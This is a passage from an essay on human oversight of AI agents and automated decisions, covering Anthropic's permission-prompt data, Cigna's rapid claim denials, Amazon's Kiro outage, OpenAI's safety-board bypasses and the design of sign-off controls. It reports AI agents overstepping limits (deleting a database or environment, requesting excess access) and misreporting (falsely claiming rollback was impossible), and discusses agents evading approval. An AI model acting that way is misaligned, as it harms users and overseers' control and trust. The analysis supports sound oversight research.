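Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show that, and Anthropic partly concedes this by saying that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. The experiment is much better evidence of reflexive clicking because the right answer was known.

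The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 per cent of single prompts. They see a plan before the work starts, while they still have the goal in mind, and they are likely to have an opinion on it. A user who can't tell whether a particular command is safe may still know that she didn't ask for a new database.

So people who routinely approve prompts can still say no. But the 39 per cent rejection rate does not show how often they catch dangerous plans. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, unrelated to safety, and Anthropic did not report planting a dangerous step in a plan to see who noticed. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so developers who treated plans as reliable guides to what it would do were taking a risk.

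### How much a person adds to the check

A person and the check can each catch what the other misses, but the person may add little. Anthropic reports that testers blocked only 6 commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that a tester approved.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
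| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or a person could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent. The check alone stopped 89.0 per cent, so adding a person to every decision would have stopped only about half a percentage point more, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

The testers and the check would together have stopped slightly more commands if their errors had been independent. The testers missed 86.4 per cent of all the commands and the check missed 11.0 per cent, so 9.5 per cent (0.864 × 0.110) would have got past both, and together they would have stopped 90.5 per cent, or about 953 commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. Chance alone would produce a number that low in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments, so the commands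 that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

However, the overlap matters less than the testers' low catch rate. Even if their errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have added only 1.5 percentage points to the total catch rate. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of what the check missed would have raised the total to 97.8 per cent, so an effective second safeguard can be very valuable.

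All of this assumes that people behave the same way with the check in place. They might do worse. If the check removes 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, the ones that reach the person are about nine times rarer, and people tend to miss rarer targets more often. They may also relax because they know the check exists. On the other hand, a person with fewer prompts to answer may read each one properly.

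The 89.6 per cent protection also depends on letting either the person or the check block a command. If testers could overrule the check, and decided exactly as they did in the experiment, protection would fall to their own 13.6 per cent. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and other researchers of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, but combinations did gain where the people were better.

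### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had been signing denials in batches. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

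Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or treatment, and sends mismatches for denial. Former employees said the doctors then signed the denials without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. The records show 121,000 denials by a single medical director in the two months, or about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases each had handled.

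If this account is right, neither fatigue nor automation bias explains how quickly the doctors signed. Both involve failing to use a chance to judge, and these doctors hardly had one because the process didn't require them to see the evidence. Their signatures met a legal requirement, but the software's list determined the outcome, much as a credit score could determine whether someone got a loan in the SCHUFA case.

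A wrong denial could take months to correct. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

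Cigna disputes much of this. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna says that 94 per cent of the claims it reviews this way are automatically approved and paid, and that the denied ones make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It adds that the process only matches codes and uses no algorithm or AI, and that most patients pay nothing extra because a provider in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for a denied service.

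These replies put the number of denials in proportion, and they make a fair point that the patient's cost affects the size of the harm, but they don't explain what a doctor can judge in 1.2 seconds. The reported average is for denials, so the claims that software paid without a doctor don't affect it. Whether code-matching counts as an algorithm also matters little, because a doctor who signs without looking adds equally little whether the denial came from a simple list or a sophisticated model.

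Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that accepting a medical director's push of a button as enough would conflict with the health plan's plain language. He was deciding whether the complaint, if true, described a breach of duty, and he made no finding that Cigna had committed one. He dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

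In its formal answer to the remaining claims, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fourth plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

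Such cases are hard to win. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that some insurers deny having used an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, and that a patient may find it difficult to prove otherwise. The patient receives a letter with a doctor's signature, which doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the claim.

### Letting a machine approve the routine requests

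If people approve nearly everything, an organisation could stop asking them about most of it. The best argument for this is that it should be compared with human review as it actually happens, and in Anthropic's experiment reviewers let 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands through. Constant prompts can also drive people to switch the prompts off or grant broad standing permissions, which leaves no check by either a human or a machine. Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards doing the same.

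Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This difference supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because different people doing different work may have chosen each mode. Anthropic also says that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes, but the same caution applies.

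Automation could improve the decisions that humans still make. Suppose that ten requests in 10,000 are dangerous, and that a check refers nine of them to the officer along with 90 harmless ones. She now reads 99 requests instead of 10,000, and one in 11 is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. People search well under those conditions. However, the tenth dangerous request takes effect without anyone being asked to approve it.

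Bainbridge's irony is a stronger objection here, because the officer would see only the unusual cases and have no routine ones to practise on. Companies may also feel pressure to keep extending the automation. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, an executive at the technology company Cognizant says the company wants to delegate more to its agents as its trust in them grows. Anthropic's next step went beyond its evidence. In an update dated 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, although it noted that the data came specifically from Claude Code.

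Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is consistent with its results if such reviews are rare and deliberate, more like judging a plan than clicking through a prompt. But the experiment tested only single prompts, so it provides no evidence that people are good at these reviews.

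### Designing the work around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues would argue that people's failure at this job proves little, because nobody designed it for them. Companies tell users to review and double-check what an agent does, but give them almost none of the means to do it. The agent determines the form and speed in which it presents its work. If engineers treated human attention as a limit on the whole system, as they treat memory or battery life, they would ask for it less often and in a form that people can use. People treat prompts and plans differently, which is some evidence for this, since the same users are far more willing to object when they get a different kind of question.

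Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that automating approvals would not remove. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and the developer counts this as a success, training may favour more summaries like it. The system could become better at obtaining approval without becoming safer, even if no one intended this. This is a hypothesis about how several known effects might combine, and they don't claim to have observed the whole cycle.

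One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, often across a plan with many steps. A second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an explanation can be wrong, and can anchor the reader to the agent's view. A third is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need overseers. They regard this as a bet on future progress, and add that training on people's preferences won't solve the problem if the people supplying them are tired.

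Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that include breaks, planted errors and asking the officer for her view before she sees the agent's. Several of these work even when her judgement is failing, which is an advantage over telling her to concentrate. But this is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from other kinds of work. Research on rare targets gives some reason to expect modest gains, along with more false alarms. Monitoring how carefully people review is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

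### Requiring proof that the oversight works

Green thinks the mistake happens earlier, when an institution assumes that a human reviewer will make a flawed algorithm safe. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because they let an agency justify adopting a doubtful system on the grounds that a person will check it, and let the agency and the vendor blame that person when the system injures someone.

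He proposes to reverse the burden of proof in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. The proposal's strength is that it doesn't rely on the individual reviewer to be diligent, or to remember accurately whether she was. If the waterworks wanted to count its controller as a safeguard, it would have to measure how many bad requests controllers catch at 3 a.m., after thirty-nine good ones, and a result like 13.6 per cent would be a reason not to count her.

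Anthropic's experiment is close to the evidence that Green's first stage requires, and it shows that such a test is practical. It lacks the second stage, because the company that ran the test also decided what followed from it. Green wrote about government, where the public can give or refuse consent. For a private insurer or software company, the only obvious equivalent is a regulator. The evidence would also become outdated, because a test of one agent is weaker evidence about its successor. If companies replace their agents every few months, a slow public review could approve oversight of a system that is no longer in use.

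The reviewing institution can also approve by habit. At Cigna, some executives wondered whether the rapid denials were legal. A former official who helped devise the process told ProPublica that they had sent the idea to the legal department, which sent it back "saying it was OK".

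## Decisions that never reach the officer

An officer who is bypassed cannot object to a decision, because the action takes effect without the authorisation it required. Cigna's doctors could at least have objected to a denial, even if they had only a second to do so.

An agent can also properly act without asking when the officer has delegated the decision in advance. No plant could run without such delegation. For example, a waterworks controller might tell the agent at 10 p.m. that it may move the chlorine threshold by up to 5 per cent until six in the morning. If the agent does so at 3 a.m. without telling her, it is acting on a decision she made five hours earlier.

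### Telling delegation from bypass

Telling the two apart requires knowing who granted the permission, what it covers, when it ends and whether the officer on duty knows about it. The standing permission for "routine alarm tuning" granted months ago at the waterworks could fail on any of these points. If the contractor who installed the agent ticked the box, the permission was never valid, because a contractor has no authority over the plant's alarms. The plant manager would have had that authority, but it is doubtful that "routine" covers an alarm that has gone off eleven times in one night, and the manager may have had only the first two weeks of testing in mind. A permission with no end date still applies after the agent, the pumps and the staff have changed.

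Sometimes the manager has validly given a permission that clearly covers the change and is still in force, but nobody has told the controller about it. Strictly speaking this isn't a bypass, since the manager had removed the need for her approval. But it is no safer for the town, because she can't watch for changes she doesn't know are possible or withdraw a permission she has never heard of. The main difference from a bypass is that an investigator can name the person who made the decision. The same problem arises at shift changes, when one controller leaves a sensible instruction in force and the next isn't told about it.

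### How approvals drop out of an organisation

Staff may work around an approval rule in their routine work even though it is still in the manual. This happens more often than an organisation deciding to ignore its own rules, which is rare.

Access rights are probably the most common way that decisions bypass the responsible officer. A rule may forbid an action that the software permits, as when Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze. Access also tends to grow, because people keep their old rights when they change jobs, and busy administrators grant broad roles when working out narrow ones would take time. Anthropic describes a case of its own in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked it. Otherwise, the software would have allowed many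 later actions that nobody had decided to allow.

Excess access matters more when agents have it. An employee who could delete a live system but has no reason to will usually never find out that she could, whereas an agent may try any action that might help it finish its task.

Emergency procedures and other exceptions can also become routine. Many software companies let engineers make an urgent fix first and fill in the approval form afterwards. If ordinary approval takes three days and the urgent route takes ten minutes, engineers will start to label ordinary changes urgent. NASA's space shuttle program is a well-known example of exceptions becoming routine. In July 1985, after finding damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, managers placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for six flights in a row. *Challenger* was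 destroyed on the next flight, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the way people come to accept such exceptions the "normalization of deviance".

A change can also escape approval if someone splits it into smaller changes or gives it another name. Suppose the waterworks requires a signature for any increase in an alarm threshold of more than 10 per cent. Five successive increases of 9 per cent need no signature, but together they raise the threshold by 54 per cent. This can happen without anyone intending it if an agent raises the threshold slightly whenever the alarm becomes a nuisance. The plant can prevent it by measuring each change from the last value that a person approved. Renaming is harder to catch because someone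 has to judge what kind of change was made. Boeing's plan for getting MCAS certified shows how much the name given to a change can matter.

Finally, a manager may tell people that approval isn't needed. Subordinates find this difficult to resist, partly because the manager is sometimes right. Approval rules don't cover every change, and somebody has to decide whether they cover a given one. But a claim like "legal says we don't need to ask" is factual, and the subordinate can check it with the lawyers.

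### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Figures on how often people grant permissions in advance are rare, but Anthropic has some for its coding agent. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

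Such a rule can be reasonable, since a programmer who runs the same harmless test forty times a day gains nothing from approving it each time. But many of the rules were much broader. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users allowed any shell command, and that another 43 per cent allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It isn't quite clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule permitted nearly anything; if only of those with rules, about a quarter of all users did. Either way, these users may have permitted far more than they intended.

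Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that switches off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who turned off every prompt with people who may have exempted one harmless command. Prompts were off from the start in 25 per cent of interactive sessions, which is a better measure of how often people work without them. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated test machines, where a bad command can do little harm, so this figure doesn't measure how many sessions were dangerous.

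Anthropic took these numbers from its own records and used them to argue for replacing prompts with its automated check. Still, they support its claim that many users are no longer choosing between the check and careful review. Users who had switched off their prompts may also have lost less protection than it seems, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked few dangerous commands.

When a programmer works alone, most of this is delegation, because the person who grants the permission is the one who would have answered the prompt. She had the authority to set a rule, even if she later forgets it. In a company, she may be granting access to data and systems that belong to other people, who don't know that she clicked "don't ask again".

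Auto mode, in which the automated check decides, is also a standing permission, but with more limits. It suspends the rules that would let the agent run anything, but keeps them in the settings file and applies them again as soon as the user changes mode. It also goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Most permissions that people write for themselves don't have a limit like this. But a user who has never chosen a mode gets this one by default, with a notice in the product, so the vendor made the initial decision to delegate.

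### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was interrupted for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. Customers use the tool to track their spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

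Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption hadn't affected computing, storage or databases, and that no customer had enquired about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company as saying that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

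If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineers authorised the deletion only by giving the agent standing permission to take any action it selected to solve the problem. No person decided to delete the environment. That would count as delegation if the engineers had the authority to delete it. They would then be responsible for delegating so much, and so might their managers, who according to Engadget had set a target for 80 per cent of staff to use Kiro every week.

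Amazon's account suggests that the responsibility lies with whoever set up the employee's access. The agent could delete the environment because it had the employee's permissions, and somebody had given the employee a role with more power than intended. By this account, nobody entitled to authorise the deletion had done so. "User error" is a slightly odd name for this, since a user may not know how much her role allows. The phrase "broader than expected" also leaves unclear who expected what.

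Misconfigured access explains why the deletion was possible, but it can't be the whole explanation if Kiro asks for approval before every action unless someone tells it not to. The employee may have seen and approved the request, switched off approval requests, or given an earlier permission that covered the deletion. The last two would be much closer to what the newspaper's sources described. Amazon's statements don't make clear which happened.

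The two accounts are therefore compatible. Engineers may have let the agent act without asking for approval, while a badly configured role gave it more permissions than they realised. The two sides disagree about which of these to call the cause, and both sources have weaknesses, since the employees are anonymous and Amazon sells the product. Amazon's comparison with manual work is partly right, because a role with excessive permissions is dangerous whoever uses it. But a person would have had to think of deleting the environment, and would probably have hesitated before doing so.

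Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This would help whichever account is right, because one person's error or excessive trust would no longer be enough to cause an incident. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

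### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new AI models before release. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies established the review process in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in another product. Staff prepared detailed records of the risks they found and what they did about them. Sign-off therefore came from a committee, and people close to OpenAI have described several occasions when the process went wrong.

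The earliest case is a test in India in late 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book about OpenAI's chief executive, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without the joint board's approval, and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied it at the time, but later reports say that the company withdrew the denial.

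Fortune (2023) found some independent evidence of such a test in a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022. A user in India complained that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged Sydney as a forerunner of its Bing chatbot. The post suggests that members of the public were talking to the system months before its launch, but it doesn't show which model the chatbot used or what the board had approved.

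If the account is right, this was a bypass, and the people responsible for the board's process at Microsoft and OpenAI may have found out only afterwards. OpenAI's directors didn't approve individual models, so Microsoft didn't need their signature, but they were supposed to oversee the company and lacked a fact they needed to do so.

The directors also reportedly received a false account. According to the same summary, Altman told them that winter that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working.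 OpenAI replied that it was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, and pointed to an independent review of the directors' decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. According to the company, the review found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Toner's complaint that Altman had misinformed the directors.

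The best evidence concerns a claim that approval was unnecessary. In May 2026, lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI played recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) relays a report that Murati said Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no".

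This is probably the episode that Windows Central had described earlier, based on a screenshot said to come from Murati's messages. In the screenshot, Altman indicated that the lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, didn't need the joint board's review. Windows Central also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations". This could mean that he denied giving such advice, which would support Murati, or that he rejected the criticism of Altman.

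Murati testified under oath about a conversation she had taken part in, so her account is much stronger evidence than a summary of a book. She now runs a competing company, but she doesn't seem to hold a grudge against Altman. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed her on this point.

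Murati's testimony, as reported, doesn't establish that the model escaped review. Someone could also have argued honestly that it didn't need one, since the companies had tied reviews to levels of capability, and a new version of a model the board had already seen might not have crossed such a level. If she is right, the problem was that the chief executive, who wanted the product out, settled the question by reporting an exemption that the lawyers hadn't given. The board was the obvious body to ask, and asking it would have left a record.

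### When going round the officer is right

An agent should still be able to bypass the officer in some emergencies. Suppose the chlorine in the town's water is ten times the safe level and the controller on duty has collapsed. An agent that followed the rule and waited for her signature before stopping the dosing pump would poison the town. Nuclear plants and aircraft have emergency exceptions for this reason, and a system that cut demand by itself might have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

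The argument is strongest for actions that stop something or return it to a known safe state. If the agent is wrong to shut the pump for twenty minutes, it does little harm. The argument is far weaker for actions that remove a protection, such as raising the alarm threshold, because a mistake may stay hidden. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when cutting off the water during a fire could kill people. The plant therefore has to work out in advance which actions are safe in which conditions.

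The rule also has to define an emergency, preferably by criteria that others can check later, such as a reading above a stated value and no answer from the controller within two minutes. Otherwise, whoever most wants to go ahead will decide what counts as one. A product launch that will miss its date is urgent for the people working on it, but nobody is hurt if it waits for a safety board.

After an emergency bypass, the first duty is to tell the officer what changed and why, because she will otherwise make her next decisions as if the plant were as she left it. She also needs to be able to reverse the change. The permission should then lapse, so that a second action needs either a new emergency or her approval. Someone outside the shift should also be told soon. An American nuclear plant that uses its emergency exception to depart from its technical specifications must notify the regulator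 within an hour. Many hospitals have a similar arrangement for medical records, known as "breaking the glass". A doctor can open the file of a patient she isn't treating if she states a reason, which the hospital can review afterwards.

A severe review might deter people from using the exception when they should. A controller who expects a disciplinary hearing may let the water get worse while she looks for a manager to agree with her. Reviewers therefore have to judge the decision on what she could have known at the time, and accept that people with this power will sometimes act on false alarms.

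The plant should also count emergency changes to the alarms. One in three years is consistent with the purpose of the exception. If there are two a week, either ordinary approval takes too long for the work or people have found that the emergency route is quicker, and the plant needs to know which before it trusts the next emergency change.

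## How to build a sign-off that keeps the officer in control

People tend to bypass an approval rule when following it is slow or seems pointless. A plant that wants few emergency changes needs an ordinary sign-off that a controller can use at 3 a.m. and sees some reason to follow. Nuclear weapons units and the operators of chemical plants and reactors did much of the design work when they wrote rules about changes, long before AI agents could propose any.

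American employers that keep large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Before they change a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, they must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating steps, the time period and who must authorise it. The rule exempts only "replacements in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's design specification. Some waterworks store enough chlorine gas for the rule to apply, but its purpose is to protect workers from catastrophic leaks, so it probably wouldn't cover an alarm on the town's drinking water.

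### Which changes need a signature

The plant would do better to sort changes by how much harm a mistake could cause, and by whether someone could undo it in time, than to rely on a list of protected settings. The agent that averaged the sensor's readings over ten minutes silenced the alarm without changing anything on such a list. Trimming a pump's speed by 2 per cent is minor and easy to undo, so the agent can do it and log it.

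The controller can also undo a higher chlorine threshold by typing the old number back in, but she will do that only once she knows something is wrong, and the higher threshold has disabled the alarm that would have alerted her. The plant should therefore ask whether anyone could reverse the resulting harm as well as the setting.

American reactor operators already use a test based on consequences. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a plant change its equipment or procedures without a licence amendment only if the change does not affect the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Four criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more cover new types of accident and malfunctions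 with new results. The last two cover the limits on barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the calculation methods used in the safety analyses.

A waterworks could copy the definition of a change from the rules for reactors, which includes anything that affects a design function or the method of controlling it. Averaging the chlorine readings would count as a change. The waterworks could also copy the paperwork. A reactor's owner who decides that a change needs no amendment must write down why, so that others can check the reason, and must send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

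The test has weaknesses. The owner applies it to its own plans, and "more than minimal" is vague enough to let the owner reach the answer it prefers. The owner also compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones, so a large change could pass as a series of small ones, like the five 9 per cent increases in the alarm threshold.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July to loosen the test by letting plants use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Plants with an acceptable validation programme could also change some methods of analysis that now need the regulator's review. Risk figures might make the judgement more consistent, but the plant would still produce them. The change doesn't appear to be final. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule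 on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, finished in October, as the first major reactor change under the same executive order.

Sorting the changes also limits how many requests reach the officer, which guards against approval fatigue. The plant can base the limit on how long a proper check takes. If testing a water sample takes fifteen minutes and the controller can spare two hours a night, she has time for eight requests. A ninth should wait for the day shift, with the old setting left in force until then. If more than eight regularly come in, the plant needs more staff, an agent that proposes fewer changes, or a wider delegation that somebody with authority has signed.

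There is some evidence against checking selectively. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns about when a second nurse checked the preparation of drugs. Of the 34 units where the second nurse checked only high-alert drugs, which can do the most harm, 24 reported five or more errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that checked every drug.

However, 9 of the 24 units with no second check also reported five or more errors, a much smaller share than among the units that checked only some drugs. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none. More likely, units start checking their riskiest drugs after they have had errors, or units that look harder for errors find more. The survey is a reason to monitor unchecked requests, but a weak reason to send every request to the officer.

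### What the officer needs on the screen

A sign-off request should show the exact change, the current state and how to undo the change. A good format for showing the exact change is the diff used by programmers, which sets the old version beside the new one and marks every difference. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one diff, so that the reviewer can judge related steps together. At a waterworks, the agent would have to prepare the batch of changes as a draft that takes effect only after approval.

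The sign-off screen should show the present state because an accurate request can still mislead. An increase from 2.4 to 2.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre looks trivial unless the screen also shows that the last value a person approved was 2.0. The screen should also show a specific way to undo the change that has worked in a test, and how long it takes. Replit's agent claimed that rollback was impossible, but it could not so easily have misled Jason Lemkin about his database if a working rollback button had appeared next to that claim.

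The controller also needs evidence that the agent didn't write. If the agent claims that a sensor failed its calibration check, she needs the maintenance record. The chemical rule requires the employer to record each inspection or test of equipment, including sensors and alarms, with the date, the person's name, the serial number, what the person did and the result. If the plant's own software fetches that record and shows it beside the agent's claim, she can see that an invented check has no entry.

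Software can also compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. But the sources have to be independent. Two sensors that share a power supply can go wrong together, and a maintenance record is no help if the agent can edit it.

People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, so the controller should have to enter their own explanation of the alarms before the screen shows the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest offering several options instead of one recommendation, and asking reviewers at high-stakes moments what evidence would change their minds. These steps might take a minute each, which is reasonable for eight requests a night but not for forty.

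### An approval that covers one change

Welders who work near dangerous chemicals already need narrow approval. The chemical rule requires a hot-work permit that gives the authorised dates, identifies the object to be worked on and confirms that the fire precautions are in place. A permit to weld one pipe on Tuesday doesn't cover a different pipe or a different day.

Software can enforce such limits more strictly than paper. When the controller approves a change, the control system can compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the sensor's name, the old value, the new value and the expiry time. Altering any of these produces a different code. The system makes a change only if its code matches the approved one, so the agent can't get approval for one sensor and apply it to four. Each approval works only once, and the system rejects the change if the current value is no longer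 the one the controller saw. When the approval expires, the system restores the old setting, so an exception for one night can't become permanent.

None of this works if the agent can change alarm settings directly. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), a violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a nuclear weapon in a zone where nobody may be alone with one, even if they touch nothing. A waterworks could likewise look for any write access an agent has to an alarm and treat it as an incident, even if the agent has never used it.

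The sign-off should also fail closed, so the threshold stays where it was if the controller doesn't answer or the approval screen crashes. Otherwise, an absent officer would appear to have agreed. But emergency stops shouldn't have to wait for an answer.

### A refusal that costs the officer nothing

Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing and fly round for another attempt (a go-around). Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots went around in only about 3 per cent of the approaches that failed their airlines' stability criteria. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, while a go-around uses fuel and takes time, and pilots have to explain it to the passengers. So a promise not to punish refusal is necessary but doesn't do much by itself.

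The plant also has to make refusal practical. If the controller refuses the change, the alarm keeps sounding. Control rooms can partly solve this by shelving the alarm, which silences it for a fixed period and then brings it back automatically. If she can shelve this one for fifteen minutes while a second alarm stays active at a higher level, she can refuse the change without having to put up with the noise.

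The plant's form can also discourage refusal, for example if approving takes one click but refusing opens a page of questions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Cigna did the opposite with its monthly productivity scorecards. A target for refusals would be no better, since controllers could meet it by refusing harmless requests.

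### When a second person helps

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule allows otherwise. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. Under the Air Force's version, they must also immediately try to stop a wrong act, and their duty lasts until authorised people relieve them or the weapon is secure. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team. Banks use a milder form, often called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a payment and another releases it.

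These rules prevent one person from doing damage alone, by mistake or on purpose. At the waterworks, having a security guard countersign the threshold change wouldn't help, because the guard couldn't tell whether the change was wrong. If a plant counted the agent as one of the two people, the controller would be the only check, because the agent wrote the request. Two competent people can still be misled by the same false summary, and the EU's two-person check on face matches has the same weakness.

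The Department of Defense allows departures from its safety rules in an emergency, but it keeps a few absolute limits. For example, nobody may release a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A waterworks could also keep a short list of actions that are never allowed, starting with switching off every chlorine alarm.

### After the signature

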